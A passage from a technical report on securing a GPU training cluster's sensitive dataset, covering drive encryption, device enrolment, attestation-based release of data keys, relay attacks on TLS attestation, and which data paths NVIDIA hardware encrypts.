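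The owner can tie a drive to one host by having the host's TPM release the unlocking key only when the TPM's registers hold the expected values. NSA describes the same arrangement for disk encryption in Windows and Red Hat Linux. A thief who moves a drive from node 17 to another server then gets only ciphertext, and so does someone who starts node 17 with an altered operating system. But once node 17 has started normally, the drive returns plaintext to any program that the host allows to read it, so the lock gives little protection against an operator who controls the running host.

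Someone with physical access may also be able to capture the unlocking key. NSA warns that probes on the circuit board can read it as it leaves a separate TPM chip. NSA suggests requiring a PIN at start-up, which is practical on a laptop but awkward for 68 servers that may all restart after a power cut.

A lock doesn't identify the drive to a remote verifier. For most drives, the register will have to rely on the serial number, which a fake drive can copy. In 2023, NSA expected SPDM, the protocol GPUs already use for attestation, to spread to drives and memory. It advises buyers to prefer parts that support SPDM.

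The drive's encryption may itself be faulty. *Self-Encrypting Deception*, a study of solid-state drives, found vulnerabilities that an attacker holding a switched-off drive could exploit, even though locking is supposed to protect against such an attacker. The Open Compute Project (2025), an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, cites the study to explain why large cloud companies generally don't trust a drive's built-in erasure. These companies destroy retired drives by default.

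The group's alternative is a specification called L.O.C.K., which builds on Caliptra, the open root of trust. A separate block in the drive manages the media keys, and the drive's ordinary firmware never has access to them. The data owner can require an additional key from a remote server for unlocking. That key is encrypted all the way to the drive, so the host relays it but cannot read it. To erase the data, the drive destroys secrets that every media key depends on, including one in its fuses, and can then report that it has done so. Google and Microsoft have committed to the design for their storage products. It would make retiring drives safer and cheaper, but an unlocked drive would still give plaintext to its host.

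### Where storage should decrypt

The owner of the example cluster has to choose which machines decrypt the 6,400 files. The storage nodes can hold only ciphertext, which the GPU nodes decrypt, or they can decrypt the files themselves and send the contents over a protected connection. A storage node whose only encryption is self-encrypting drives fits the second design, because its host receives plaintext.

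| | GPU nodes decrypt | Storage nodes decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that handle plaintext | 64 | 68 |
| What an attacker gets from a storage node | Ciphertext, file sizes and access times | Every file that the node can decrypt |
| Decryption work at 80 gigabytes per second | 1.25 gigabytes per second on each GPU node | 20 gigabytes per second on each storage node |
| Main advantage | Four fewer servers to trust with the data | Storage can select records and limit what each GPU node receives |

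GPU nodes need the plaintext in either design, so decrypting in storage adds four trusted servers without removing any. It also concentrates the decryption on those four servers. At 250 gigabytes per second, NVIDIA's guideline for a better-equipped unit, each storage node would have to decrypt 62.5 gigabytes per second and then encrypt the data again for the network.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the same principle applied to the servers that handle AI requests from its customers' devices. The load balancers that forward requests have no decryption keys, so Apple can leave them out of the group of machines trusted with the contents.

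A storage node that holds only ciphertext can still delete files or return an old file in place of a new one. Authenticated encryption detects any change to the ciphertext, but not the substitution of an old but valid file. To detect substitution, the owner can give each GPU node a signed list of the 6,400 current hashes, which takes up about 205 kilobytes. The owner also needs a backup in case files are deleted. The owner should still enrol these nodes, but a mistake in one of their records would not expose the data.

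Decrypting in storage makes more sense when researchers are allowed to see only part of each file, such as selected fields in a health record. The storage node can then remove the rest before sending the file to the GPU node. The example cluster trains on whole files, so it has nothing to remove, and decrypting on the GPU node is the better choice.

With that choice, the most sensitive drives are the ones in the GPU nodes, where the training program may cache decrypted files. Caching ciphertext and decrypting it on every pass would be safer. Another option is to encrypt the cache with a key that disappears at restart. Apple's servers do this by picking new random keys for their data volume at every reboot and never storing them. The drawback is that a restarted node has to fetch its files over the storage fabric again.

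### Network cards and management controllers

A network card runs its own firmware and can write directly to the host's memory. A data processing unit also has its own processors and operating system. NVIDIA supports attestation on its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and on the BlueField-3 data processing unit.

A ConnectX-9's identity starts with four certificates, three in its firmware image and one that NVIDIA adds during manufacture. According to NVIDIA, the card creates two more each time it starts and signs its measurements with the last one's key. Customers can install their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. When NVIDIA added attestation to the older ConnectX-7, it worked only on "secure" cards with production certificates, so the purchase order has to specify those cards.

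NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its ConnectX cards both online and with its firmware releases, according to its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A site without an internet connection can therefore bring in a firmware update together with the values for checking it.

Since these parts are inside the server, a remote verifier usually needs another component to relay its requests. NVIDIA documents this process for its GB200 system's switch tray, which connects GPUs across a rack. The baseboard management controller collects signed measurements of its own firmware, the host processor's start-up firmware, a programmable chip and two switch chips. Separate roots of trust sign these measurements, so a compromised controller can't alter them unnoticed. But it could return old ones if it chose the nonce. In one of NVIDIA's interfaces, the controller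 generates the nonce if the user doesn't supply one, so a data owner should always supply it. The controller doesn't provide the tray's TPM quotes, but the switch's operating system provides both the quotes and the measurements, so a verifier can do the full check over one connection.

### Certificates for services

The storage service on one node must also identify which program on another node is requesting a file. It can do this with mutual TLS, in which both ends of the encrypted connection present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does.

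A program should receive one of these certificates only if its machine passes the check. For example, a program on node 17 generates a key pair and asks for a certificate. The issuing service checks the node's TPM quote and GPU reports against the register. If they match, it signs a certificate that names the program and the node and expires after, say, an hour. *What Attestation is*, a technical introduction, lists certificates, network access and unlocked storage among the things an enrolled machine can receive after passing.

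If node 17 fails its next check, it gets no new certificate and can't open new connections once the old one expires, even if nobody remembers to revoke the old one. With hourly certificates, one program on each of 68 servers needs 1,632 a day, so issuing them has to be automatic. This adds a point of failure, because an outage of more than an hour at the issuing service would leave every program without a valid certificate. The private key also needs protection, because if it is in ordinary memory, the operator can copy it and impersonate the program from another machine until the certificate expires.

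### Enrolling a server, in order

Enrolment begins with the purchase order, in which the buyer should request a platform certificate, the manufacturer's signed statement of a server's model, serial number and internal parts. A reseller who adds or swaps parts should issue a supplementary certificate for the changes. NSA reported in 2023 that most server makers offered platform certificates, some only as an option.

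When the server arrives, staff inspect it for tampering and compare the tags on its parts with the order. Apple, which is much stricter, photographs the components of each server at high resolution in the factory, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. The server gets its certificate only after several teams at the data centre have checked it again, using data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. Most buyers have no access to the factory, so they must rely more on the supplier's records.

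Next, staff connect the server to an isolated network, as NSA advises, in case it arrived compromised. They boot it from the owner's software and read the identities of the TPM, GPUs, network cards and drives. They also send a fresh challenge to each part that has a key, because otherwise someone could enrol a fake part with a copied certificate.

They then compare the results with the platform certificate. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates this step in a prototype that uses tools from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. NSA recommends a contract that lets the buyer return any server that fails this check. Parts that the certificate identifies only by serial number need more care, so for the GPUs, the owner should ask the supplier for a signed list of device identity keys.

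If everything matches, the owner signs the record. The owner can also issue its own certificate for each device that supports this. The Open Compute Project, which has an unfinished draft standard for the process, points out that the owner then has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys only during enrolment. Someone who steals those keys later can forge the manufacturer's certificates but not the owner's. Ordinary certificate requests don't show which device created the key, so the draft has the device sign the request and a nonce with a key that the owner already trusts.

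The record has to link the parts of each node. For node 18, it would hold the TPM's two public keys, the identities of GPUs 137 to 144, the network cards, the drives, and the rack and position. Staff can test the link by switching off node 18 and confirming that all eight GPUs stop responding. The rack position is entered by a person, and no key in the server confirms it. The register should also list the seven management servers in NVIDIA's design and mark them as machines that must never receive data keys.

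No single person should be able to change the register. Otherwise, an administrator could enrol a server at home, and it would pass every later check. Two people should sign each change, and the second should read the identities from the machine again instead of approving what the first typed. This makes bribery harder and catches ordinary mistakes, though two people could still conspire.

### Repairs, updates and moves

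Repairs can change a server's identity. If a technician replaces the main board of node 18 and the TPM is on it, the node comes back with new keys but the same case and front tag. The register has to treat it as a new host. A replacement network card also needs a new record, and it may change the value in register 2 of the TPM. NIST includes replacement parts in its acceptance check and repeats the check while servers are in use to catch unreported swaps.

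Firmware updates change measurements on many machines at once. The safest order is to add the new reference values, update the nodes in batches, and remove the old values when the last node has finished. Removing the old values too early locks out nodes still waiting for the update, while keeping them afterward lets an attacker reinstall the old firmware, with its known flaws, and still pass the check. Disk keys sealed to the old measurements also need preparation before the update, because the TPM won't release them afterward.

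The owner's own certificates can cause a similar problem. Some devices derive their identity key partly from their firmware, so a firmware update changes the key and the certificate stops working. The Open Compute Project notes that the certificate works again if the old firmware is reinstalled. To retire the certificate permanently, the owner has to put it on a revocation list.

Moving a GPU to another node is physically easy, but it makes both nodes' records inaccurate. If GPU 137 goes from node 18 to an empty slot in node 40, its key remains valid, but node 18 now has one GPU fewer than its record lists, and node 40 has one that its record doesn't list. A strict policy blocks both nodes until two people approve the move.

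Before a retired server leaves the building, staff should delete its record from the register. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend wiping the owner's keys but keeping the manufacturer's, which the next owner will need. The server can therefore still prove that it is genuine, and a verifier that relies on an outdated register will still treat it as approved. Staff must also destroy the drives or erase them by a method the owner trusts.

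### How quickly the register goes out of date

We estimate the work by assuming that each GPU node has ten drives, each storage node has 24, and staff replace 5% of all parts each year.

| Part | Records | Replacements a year | Replacements a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 512 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Servers | 68 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Drives | 736 | 36.8 | 3.1 |
| Total | 1,316 | 65.8 | 5.5 |

Each replacement removes one record and adds another, so there are about 11 changes a month. Including the network cards, ten in each GPU node and two in each storage node, would bring this to about 16. Two people can easily manage that if they make each change promptly.

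Suppose instead that they update the register once a month. A new part then goes unregistered for half a month on average, so at any time two or three parts are in use but unregistered, typically including one GPU. If the policy requires an exact match, each unregistered part blocks its node, and a training job that needs all 64 GPU nodes can't start. With daily updates, the average number of unregistered parts falls to about 0.1.

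Wrongful admissions come from old records that staff don't delete. If staff add every new part but never remove the old ones, after three years the register still lists as approved about 77 GPUs and ten servers that have left the cluster. A single old GPU isn't much use to an attacker if the policy also checks the host and the other seven GPUs in it. But a GPU node sold whole, with its TPM and all eight GPUs, fully matches its old record, so the buyer has an approved machine.

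Wrongly admitted nodes are easy to miss because nobody complains about them, whereas a researcher will complain within minutes if a node is wrongly refused. The owner can correct for this by regularly challenging every machine in the register over the cluster's own management network, and suspending any that fails to answer until staff have found it.

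## Releasing data keys only to approved machines

A register of approved machines protects data only if some service denies access to machines that aren't in it. In the example cluster, the data owner runs a key server on its own hardware to do this. The storage nodes hold only ciphertext, so a machine needs keys from this server to read any of the data.

### Three ways to tie data to a machine

Releasing keys after attestation takes the most work of three common methods. The simplest is an allow-list, where storage answers requests only from certain network addresses. Machine certificates fall in between and require each node to prove that it holds a private key.

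| Method | What the service checks | Whom it stops | Who defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The network address a request comes from | An outsider with a stolen password but no place on the network | The operator, who assigns the addresses |
| Machine certificate | Possession of a private key | A machine that has taken over an approved address | The operator, who can copy the key or run altered software that uses it |
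| Key release after attestation | Signed evidence about hardware and software | An operator who swaps machines or alters software | An owner who extracts a chip's key, or a researcher whose approved program copies the data |

An allow-list takes almost no effort and is worth keeping as an outer layer. Keeping a certificate's private key in the node's TPM prevents the key from being copied, but the operator can still start altered software on the same node and have the TPM sign for it. If the owner ties the key to the TPM's registers to prevent this, the certificate then depends on a kind of attestation.

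If storage sends out readable files, the first two methods protect them only if every request goes through the checking service. Someone who steals the drives bypasses that service, but with key release the thief gets only ciphertext.

### The roles in a remote check

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to a check on whether a machine can be trusted with data. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine in an unknown state.

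The attester, here a GPU node, produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the key server, uses that result to decide whether to release a key.

The verifier and the relying party, here the key server, each apply their own policy. The verifier's policy covers the hardware and firmware, and NVIDIA or Intel can apply it for many customers. The key server's policy contains the data owner's decisions about who may have which data.

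Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a node's evidence to reach the verifier. In the passport model, the node sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to any service that requires it. The hourly certificates for services work this way. In the background-check model, the node sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. This model suits data keys better because the key server chooses the nonce and no reusable result stays on the node.

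### A key request from start to finish

Suppose node 18 is about to train on its share of the dataset, files 1,701 to 1,800. Before the cluster received any data, the owner encrypted each of the 6,400 files with its own random 256-bit data key. A single key would be simpler, but any machine that received it could decrypt all 40 terabytes.

The owner also encrypted, or "wrapped", each data key under a master key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that is attached to the key server and uses keys without revealing them. The wrapped keys take up only about 205 kilobytes, plus some overhead, and can sit beside the files on the storage nodes.

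When the job starts, the confidential virtual machine on node 18 generates a new key pair, *pk* and *sk*, and keeps the private key *sk* in protected memory. It asks the key server for its 100 data keys, and the server replies with a nonce *n*. The virtual machine computes

*d* = H(*n* ‖ *pk*)

and asks the host processor for a signed report that contains *d*. AMD's processors have a field in the report for this purpose and sign whatever the virtual machine puts there. The same report contains a measurement of the software that the virtual machine started with. The *KBS attestation protocol*, which the open-source key server described below uses, also binds a hash of the nonce and a fresh public key to the hardware evidence.

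The virtual machine then challenges its eight GPUs, using *d* as the nonce, and sends all nine reports to the key server. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and adds its own evidence about how they fit together.

The evidence that the GPUs are in node 18 comes from the processor's report, which covers the software that opened the encrypted sessions with the GPUs and collected their reports. If that software is the approved version, it reports only the GPUs it is using. Matching nonces don't show this, since any genuine GPU will sign any nonce. The verifier therefore has to accept the processor's evidence before it can trust the GPU reports to describe this machine. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) introduced a policy format for evaluating both kinds of evidence together and producing one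 token.

The key server forwards the reports to the verifier, checks the signature on the result and applies the owner's policy. If every condition holds, it unwraps the 100 data keys, encrypts them to *pk* and sends them. The host software that carries the message can't read it, because only the virtual machine has *sk*.

The key server records each decision, including refusals, along with the node, device identities, job, files and policy version. The log should be kept on a system where the cluster's operator can't delete entries. Access to it should also be limited, because evidence reveals which machines run weak firmware. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers could use this information to choose targets.

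Finally, the node may use the keys only for a limited period, called a lease, and must attest again with a new nonce to renew it.

### A sample policy

The key server releases the key for file *f* to public key *pk* only if every condition in this table is true. It refuses in all other cases, including when a value is missing or the verifier returns an error.

| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
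| Enrolled devices | The processor and eight different GPUs all belong to one node in the register, and that node is not suspended |
| Firmware | Every measurement matches a current reference value, and no version is older than the owner's minimum |
| Debugging | Debugging is off on the processor, the GPUs and the virtual machine's image, and the GPUs are in confidential mode |
| Approved job | The measured software and settings are those of a job that two people have approved |
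| Dataset | The approval covers the dataset that contains *f*, and *f* is on this node's list |
| Freshness | The key server issued *n* less than 60 seconds ago, has not accepted it before, and finds H(*n* ‖ *pk*) in the processor's report |
| Expiry | The job's approval has not run out; the new lease lasts 15 minutes |

For the row on devices, the register also needs an identifier for each host processor, because the TPM's keys don't appear in the processor's report. AMD's report includes a chip ID that can serve as this identifier.

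The debugging condition should cover the whole time since the machine started. Otherwise an operator could turn debugging on, change something and turn it off again before the check. In Google's Confidential Space, a service for processing shared data in confidential virtual machines, a policy can require the value "disabled-since-boot", which identifies the production image (Google Cloud, *Attestation assertions*).

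The condition on approved jobs is easy to get wrong. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs packaged programs (containers) inside confidential virtual machines. By default, two different programs can have the same measurements. This is intentional, but the project warns that if programs are allowed to request reports, two parties' programs could produce interchangeable ones. To distinguish jobs, the owner has to put something specific to the job into the measured settings, such as a hash of the training program.

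Even a policy that names the program can fail to detect a substitute. In August 2026, the German company Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in its product Contrast, whose automatically generated policies did not detect every swapped container image. A data owner should test a new policy with a program it should reject.

### Trustee, an available key-release system

Confidential Containers includes a key-release system called Trustee, and Red Hat distributes its own build of it. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service checks the evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the expected measurements. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* describes the Key Broker Service as the relying party, as RFC 9334 defines the term, and the Attestation Service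 checks evidence on its behalf.

A node requests a secret by its three-part path, which for one file's key could be "genomes/file-key/1701". Trustee then applies two of the three policies listed in Confidential Containers' *Policies*. The attestation policy sets how to judge the hardware evidence, and the resource policy sets which secrets each program may receive.

The third policy applies inside the virtual machine and limits what the host can ask the software there to do. The host needs some control, for example to start and stop a container. But if it can also run any command inside, the operator can read the decrypted training data without breaking the hardware's protection. NVIDIA therefore tells users to attach this policy to the job so that attestation covers it.

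By default, Trustee refuses a client that presents no valid hardware evidence. This default is a sensible start, but it falls far short of the sample policy because it sets no requirements for the software inside the virtual machine. The owner has to add the conditions on devices, firmware, jobs and datasets. Trustee also uses NVIDIA's online service by default to check GPU evidence.

The owner also has to know which version of the verifier is running. NVIDIA's instructions for a test installation use version 0.21.0 of Trustee, but that version's configuration file downloads whatever images are currently labeled "latest". NVIDIA gives exact identifiers to use instead. An owner who reviews one version of the code and installs Trustee without using those identifiers could be trusting a different version with the keys.

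### Tying the evidence to the connection

Encrypting the data keys to *pk* protects them from anyone who doesn't have *sk*. Some systems instead send secrets directly over an encrypted connection once the machine at the other end has shown valid evidence. This is safe only if that machine produced the evidence itself.

Such connections usually use TLS. It begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. If the evidence contains only a nonce, an attacker can open a connection to the key server and relay node 18's evidence. Every check passes, but the key server's encrypted connection is with the attacker.

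In March 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented a formal analysis of this problem, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, to an IETF working group. They studied systems that put the evidence into the handshake. They modelled TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

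The researchers listed seven values that the evidence could include to tie it to the connection: two kinds of nonce, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and three combinations. All the implementations they examined, including those of Meta, Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI, were vulnerable to relay attacks. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the problem. The researchers later reported a formal proof that all seven values are insecure.

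The attack is easier if the evidence contains only a nonce, as in Meta's design at the time, because the attacker needs no stolen secret. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which could leak through a software flaw or from whoever installed it.

Cocos AI's design includes both a nonce and a public key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding in the company's response, *TLS and TEEs*, but argue that an attacker targeting their product would first have to extract the private key from a confidential virtual machine. They concede that the protocol's security then depends entirely on that key staying secret.

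An attacker might be able to guess the key without breaking in if software generated it from poorly randomised numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return such numbers while signalling success. Nobody has shown this attack against one of these products, but the possibility weakens the argument that memory isolation is enough.

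The same document, from September, records how developers responded. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed the flaw with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July an industry group archived its vulnerable demonstration code, and the engineers behind one proposed standard withdrew their proposal. In September another developer, Privasys, moved its software to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's and Edgeless Systems' implementations vulnerable.

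This argument is disputed. A rival proposal keeps attestation in the handshake and adds further checks afterwards, and four people helped write both that proposal and the proposed repair. For long training jobs, the repair looks like the better choice. The key server has to repeat the check after the handshake anyway, so also checking during the handshake adds complexity for little benefit.

The repair is in Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. The two ends complete an ordinary handshake, and then the key server sends its nonce *n*. Each end derives a value *E* from the nonce and the secrets of their shared connection, using a standard TLS function called an exporter. The node puts

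*b* = H(*pk*ₜ ‖ *E*)

into its evidence, where *pk*ₜ is the public key in its TLS certificate. The key server computes *b* for itself and rejects the evidence if the two values differ.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the key server and another to node 18. The two connections have different secrets, so the evidence from node 18 contains the wrong *b*. Stealing a certificate key doesn't make the secrets match, because each connection also uses fresh ones. The key server can also encrypt the data keys with the public key from a pair made for the request. An attacker who obtained the matching private key would still need to defeat the connection's protection.

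Sardar and colleagues require attestation to finish before either end sends application data, and they forbid resuming an old connection, which would change *E*. According to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent an application from using the connection too early. A key server can do this easily because its own code can hold back the keys until the policy check passes. The design also requires the TLS software to run inside the protected environment, generate its key there and be included in the measurements.

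The March analysis reported no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, but this is weaker than a proof of security. Two days later, Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, asked the IETF's cryptography research group whether it recommended a more detailed kind of proof. In early November 2026, the repair was still an individual proposal that the IETF had not adopted as a standard.

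### What a revoked node can still read

Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. A lease limits how long the key server relies on an old answer. Suppose the owner suspends node 18 just after it has renewed a 15-minute lease, and the node can read 2 gigabytes per second. Before the lease ends it can read

2 GB/s × 900 s = 1,800 GB,

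or 1.8 terabytes. That is 288 files, or 4.5% of the dataset.

If the node has keys for only its own 100 files, it can read at most 100 × 6.25 = 625 gigabytes, however long the lease lasts. In general, after revocation, a node with reading speed *r*, a lease of length *T* and keys for *k* files of size *s* can read at most the smaller of *rT* and *ks*.

| Lease | Keys for all 6,400 files | Keys for 100 files | Renewals a day for 64 nodes |
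|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.2 TB | 625 GB | 1,536 |
| 15 minutes | 1.8 TB | 625 GB | 6,144 |
| 5 minutes | 600 GB | 600 GB | 18,432 |
| 1 minute | 120 GB | 120 GB | 92,160 |

With 100 keys per node, a lease has to be shorter than about 5 minutes and 12 seconds to reduce the exposure any further. Renewing leases every 15 minutes requires the verifier to check 49,152 GPU reports a day. Limiting each node to its own files protects the data with less work than shortening the lease.

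Limiting the number of keys a node holds is also more reliable than limiting how long it holds them, because a lease works only if something enforces it. Approved software will delete the keys on time if it has a correct clock. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments have no trustworthy clock, so an operator could slow the host's clock and keep the lease open. A compromised program can ignore the lease. The storage nodes should therefore stop sending ciphertext to a node when its lease ends, using a clock that the node can't change. This doesn't help if the node has already copied the ciphertext. A node with all 6,400 keys and a full copy can read all 40 terabytes, while one with 100 keys can decrypt at most 625 gigabytes.

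Reshuffling can remove this benefit. Training usually goes through the dataset in passes called epochs, and developers often change the order between them so that the model doesn't learn from the same groupings each time. If the owner reassigns whole files to nodes at random for each epoch, node 18 gets 100 files each time, many of them new. After *e* epochs, the expected share of the dataset for which it has received keys is

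1 − (63/64)^*e*.

A node that secretly keeps its old keys and data can accumulate about 15% of the dataset, or 5.8 terabytes, after 10 epochs, and half after 44. The 625-gigabyte limit holds only for a node that deletes them. If the training program instead draws individual records at random from the whole dataset, every node needs nearly all the keys from the start, and the benefit is gone in the first epoch.

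The owner can keep the benefit by fixing each node's 100 files and shuffling only the records within them. This makes the training order less random, which may affect the model. As a compromise, the owner can reshuffle files within groups of eight nodes, so no node ever gets keys for more than 800 files, or 5 terabytes.

These figures cover only reads after revocation. Expiry can't undo earlier reads, because the key server can't erase copies in the node's memory, on its flash disks or in another building. If node 18 has finished one epoch, it has already read all 625 gigabytes of its share. Re-encrypting the files with new keys stops the old keys from opening the new copies, but anyone who kept the old ciphertext and keys can still read the data.

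Renewal detects a suspended node, a revoked certificate or a restart with different firmware, but it can miss an attacker who has taken over the running program. The measurements may date from when the virtual machine started, perhaps three weeks earlier, so the attacker can keep renewing the lease.

### How key release goes wrong

A common mistake is to write a policy that accepts any genuine GPU. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company letting every healthy laptop from one manufacturer onto its network when it only wants to admit its own. Checking each GPU against the owner's register prevents this.

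Sometimes the policy lists the right devices but checks too little of the verifier's result. Trustee can grade the processor and the GPUs separately as affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. A rule that refuses only a "contraindicated" processor would release keys even if the verifier had reached no conclusion about the processor, and regardless of the GPUs' grade. The rule should require "affirming" for both.

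The verifier's code can also skip a check by mistake. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept evidence from AMD processors even when the field for the hash of the nonce and public key was empty. The hardware's signature could still be valid, but without the hash, nothing linked the evidence to the request. Before the system goes live, the owner should test the key server with evidence that has missing fields, an old nonce or the wrong public key, and confirm that the server refuses each one.

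If administrators handle outages by releasing keys when the verifier doesn't answer, an attacker who can block traffic to the verifier can turn off the check. The key server should refuse new nodes during an outage, but it could extend the leases of nodes that passed their last check. An extra hour allows a bad node with all the keys to read up to 7.2 terabytes more. A bad node with only 100 keys could still read no more than 625 gigabytes in total. A second verifier at another site would make such extensions rarer.

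Removing an out-of-date reference value from the verifier doesn't cancel the results the verifier has already issued. In the passport model, a node can keep showing a result from before the change until that result expires, so after an urgent security fix the owner should cancel outstanding results and make every node attest again.

The last weakness is that anyone who can edit the policy can get around it without attacking the hardware, by adding a device, lowering the minimum firmware version or switching off a condition. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* shows that its build of Trustee keeps the processor, GPU and resource policies and the reference-value settings in config maps. These are ordinary configuration records in Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, and any administrator with sufficient rights can change them. If Trustee runs on the same cluster as the training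 job, the operator whom the policy is supposed to restrict can rewrite it.

The data owner should assign the key server and verifier to separate administrators and require two people to sign each policy change. The key server should check both signatures before it loads the new policy. An administrator who controls the key server's software could remove that check, so the hardware security module should also require two people's approval before it lets new software use the master key.

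## What can still leave an approved machine

After node 18 receives its 100 data keys, the key server can't control what happens to the files those keys unlock. The confidential virtual machine decrypts them, and the data passes through memory, cables and disks on its way into a trained model. Hardware protects the first part of this path on all recent NVIDIA platforms, but it protects the links between GPUs only on newer ones. It can't protect a model that someone has exported in readable form.

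### From host memory to the GPU

The plaintext first appears in the virtual machine's memory. The host's AMD or Intel processor encrypts that memory with a key the operator's software never holds, so an operator who reads it through the host gets ciphertext. (An attacker who attaches equipment to the memory modules is harder to stop.)

The GPU can't read this memory either. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual workaround, a "bounce buffer" in ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all access. The virtual machine encrypts each block of data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU fetches the block and decrypts it internally. Each block carries a tag that lets the receiver detect any alteration. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a block that the operator records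 and replays fails the check.

Blackwell GPUs can avoid the buffer with TDISP, a newer standard that gives the GPU direct access over an encrypted link. The host processor, firmware and driver must support it. The eight-GPU server tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) still used the buffer.

Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU needs plaintext in its memory to compute, though some descriptions call that data encrypted. A firewall blocks the host from reading this plaintext. On the H100, the memory also sits in the same package as the processor, so a thief would have to open the package to attach probes. NVIDIA's confidential mode isn't meant to stop physical attacks that sophisticated. The RTX PRO 6000 has its memory outside the package and, according to NVIDIA (2025), encrypts the traffic to it.

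### What outsiders could check

Gu and colleagues traced six paths between the host and a single H100. They found the main contents encrypted or signed wherever they could look, but some of the surrounding information was exposed.

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | The driver's instructions to the GPU, and the replies | Encrypted contents; the host can read most of the metadata and change some of it |
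| Driver memory transfers | Data the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | Encrypted contents; timing can reveal something about size |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | Encrypted contents; the host can see when a report arrives |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between host and GPU | Encrypted pages; some queue and signalling structures are unprotected |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Signed but readable commands; the completion signal is unprotected |
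| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Training data, model weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

An operator could use the exposed metadata to infer what kind of work the GPU is doing. The operator might also change some of the metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which could disrupt a training run. None of these findings gives the operator a readable training record.

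The last row matters most to the data owner because that path carries the training data. Gu and colleagues reasoned that large transfers there must be encrypted, but they couldn't inspect the software to confirm it. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the host and, observing from outside the software, counted 17,505 calls to the decryption library, covering 8.44 gibibytes. This suggests the bulk data was encrypted, though it doesn't rule out leaks in smaller messages.

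Gu and colleagues' scan of the H100's control registers is another partial check. Turning on confidential mode cut the number of positions that returned values from about 333,000 (7.94% of the total) to 1,042. Nearly all the others returned zero, but a zero can mean either a blocked register or an empty position. The scan didn't test whether the host could still write to hidden registers. It also provides little evidence about the training data, since these registers mainly control the hardware.

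### Links between GPUs and between nodes

GPUs that train one model together constantly exchange intermediate results and gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. This traffic can reveal the training data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from gradients alone. Their method works best on small batches, so large training runs are less exposed, but an owner should still treat the traffic as sensitive.

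Inside a server, gradients travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in one confidential virtual machine, but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption to improve performance. The host's software can't read GPU memory in this mode, but someone who tapped the NVLink connections could read the traffic.

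Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. It does this with dedicated circuits, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them.

| Place | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
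|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | The AMD or Intel processor encrypts it | Same | Within the protected domain, with NVIDIA's own Vera processors |
| Host-to-GPU transfers | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Same, or a direct encrypted link where supported | Within the protected domain |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Same | Within the protected domain |
| NVLink | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |
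| Network between nodes | Training software must encrypt | Same | Network card can encrypt |
| Caches, checkpoints and logs | Training software must encrypt | Same | Same; network card can speed up storage encryption |
| Exported model | No hardware protection | Same | Same |

The Rubin column relies on NVIDIA's own descriptions. Gu and colleagues examined only the H100.

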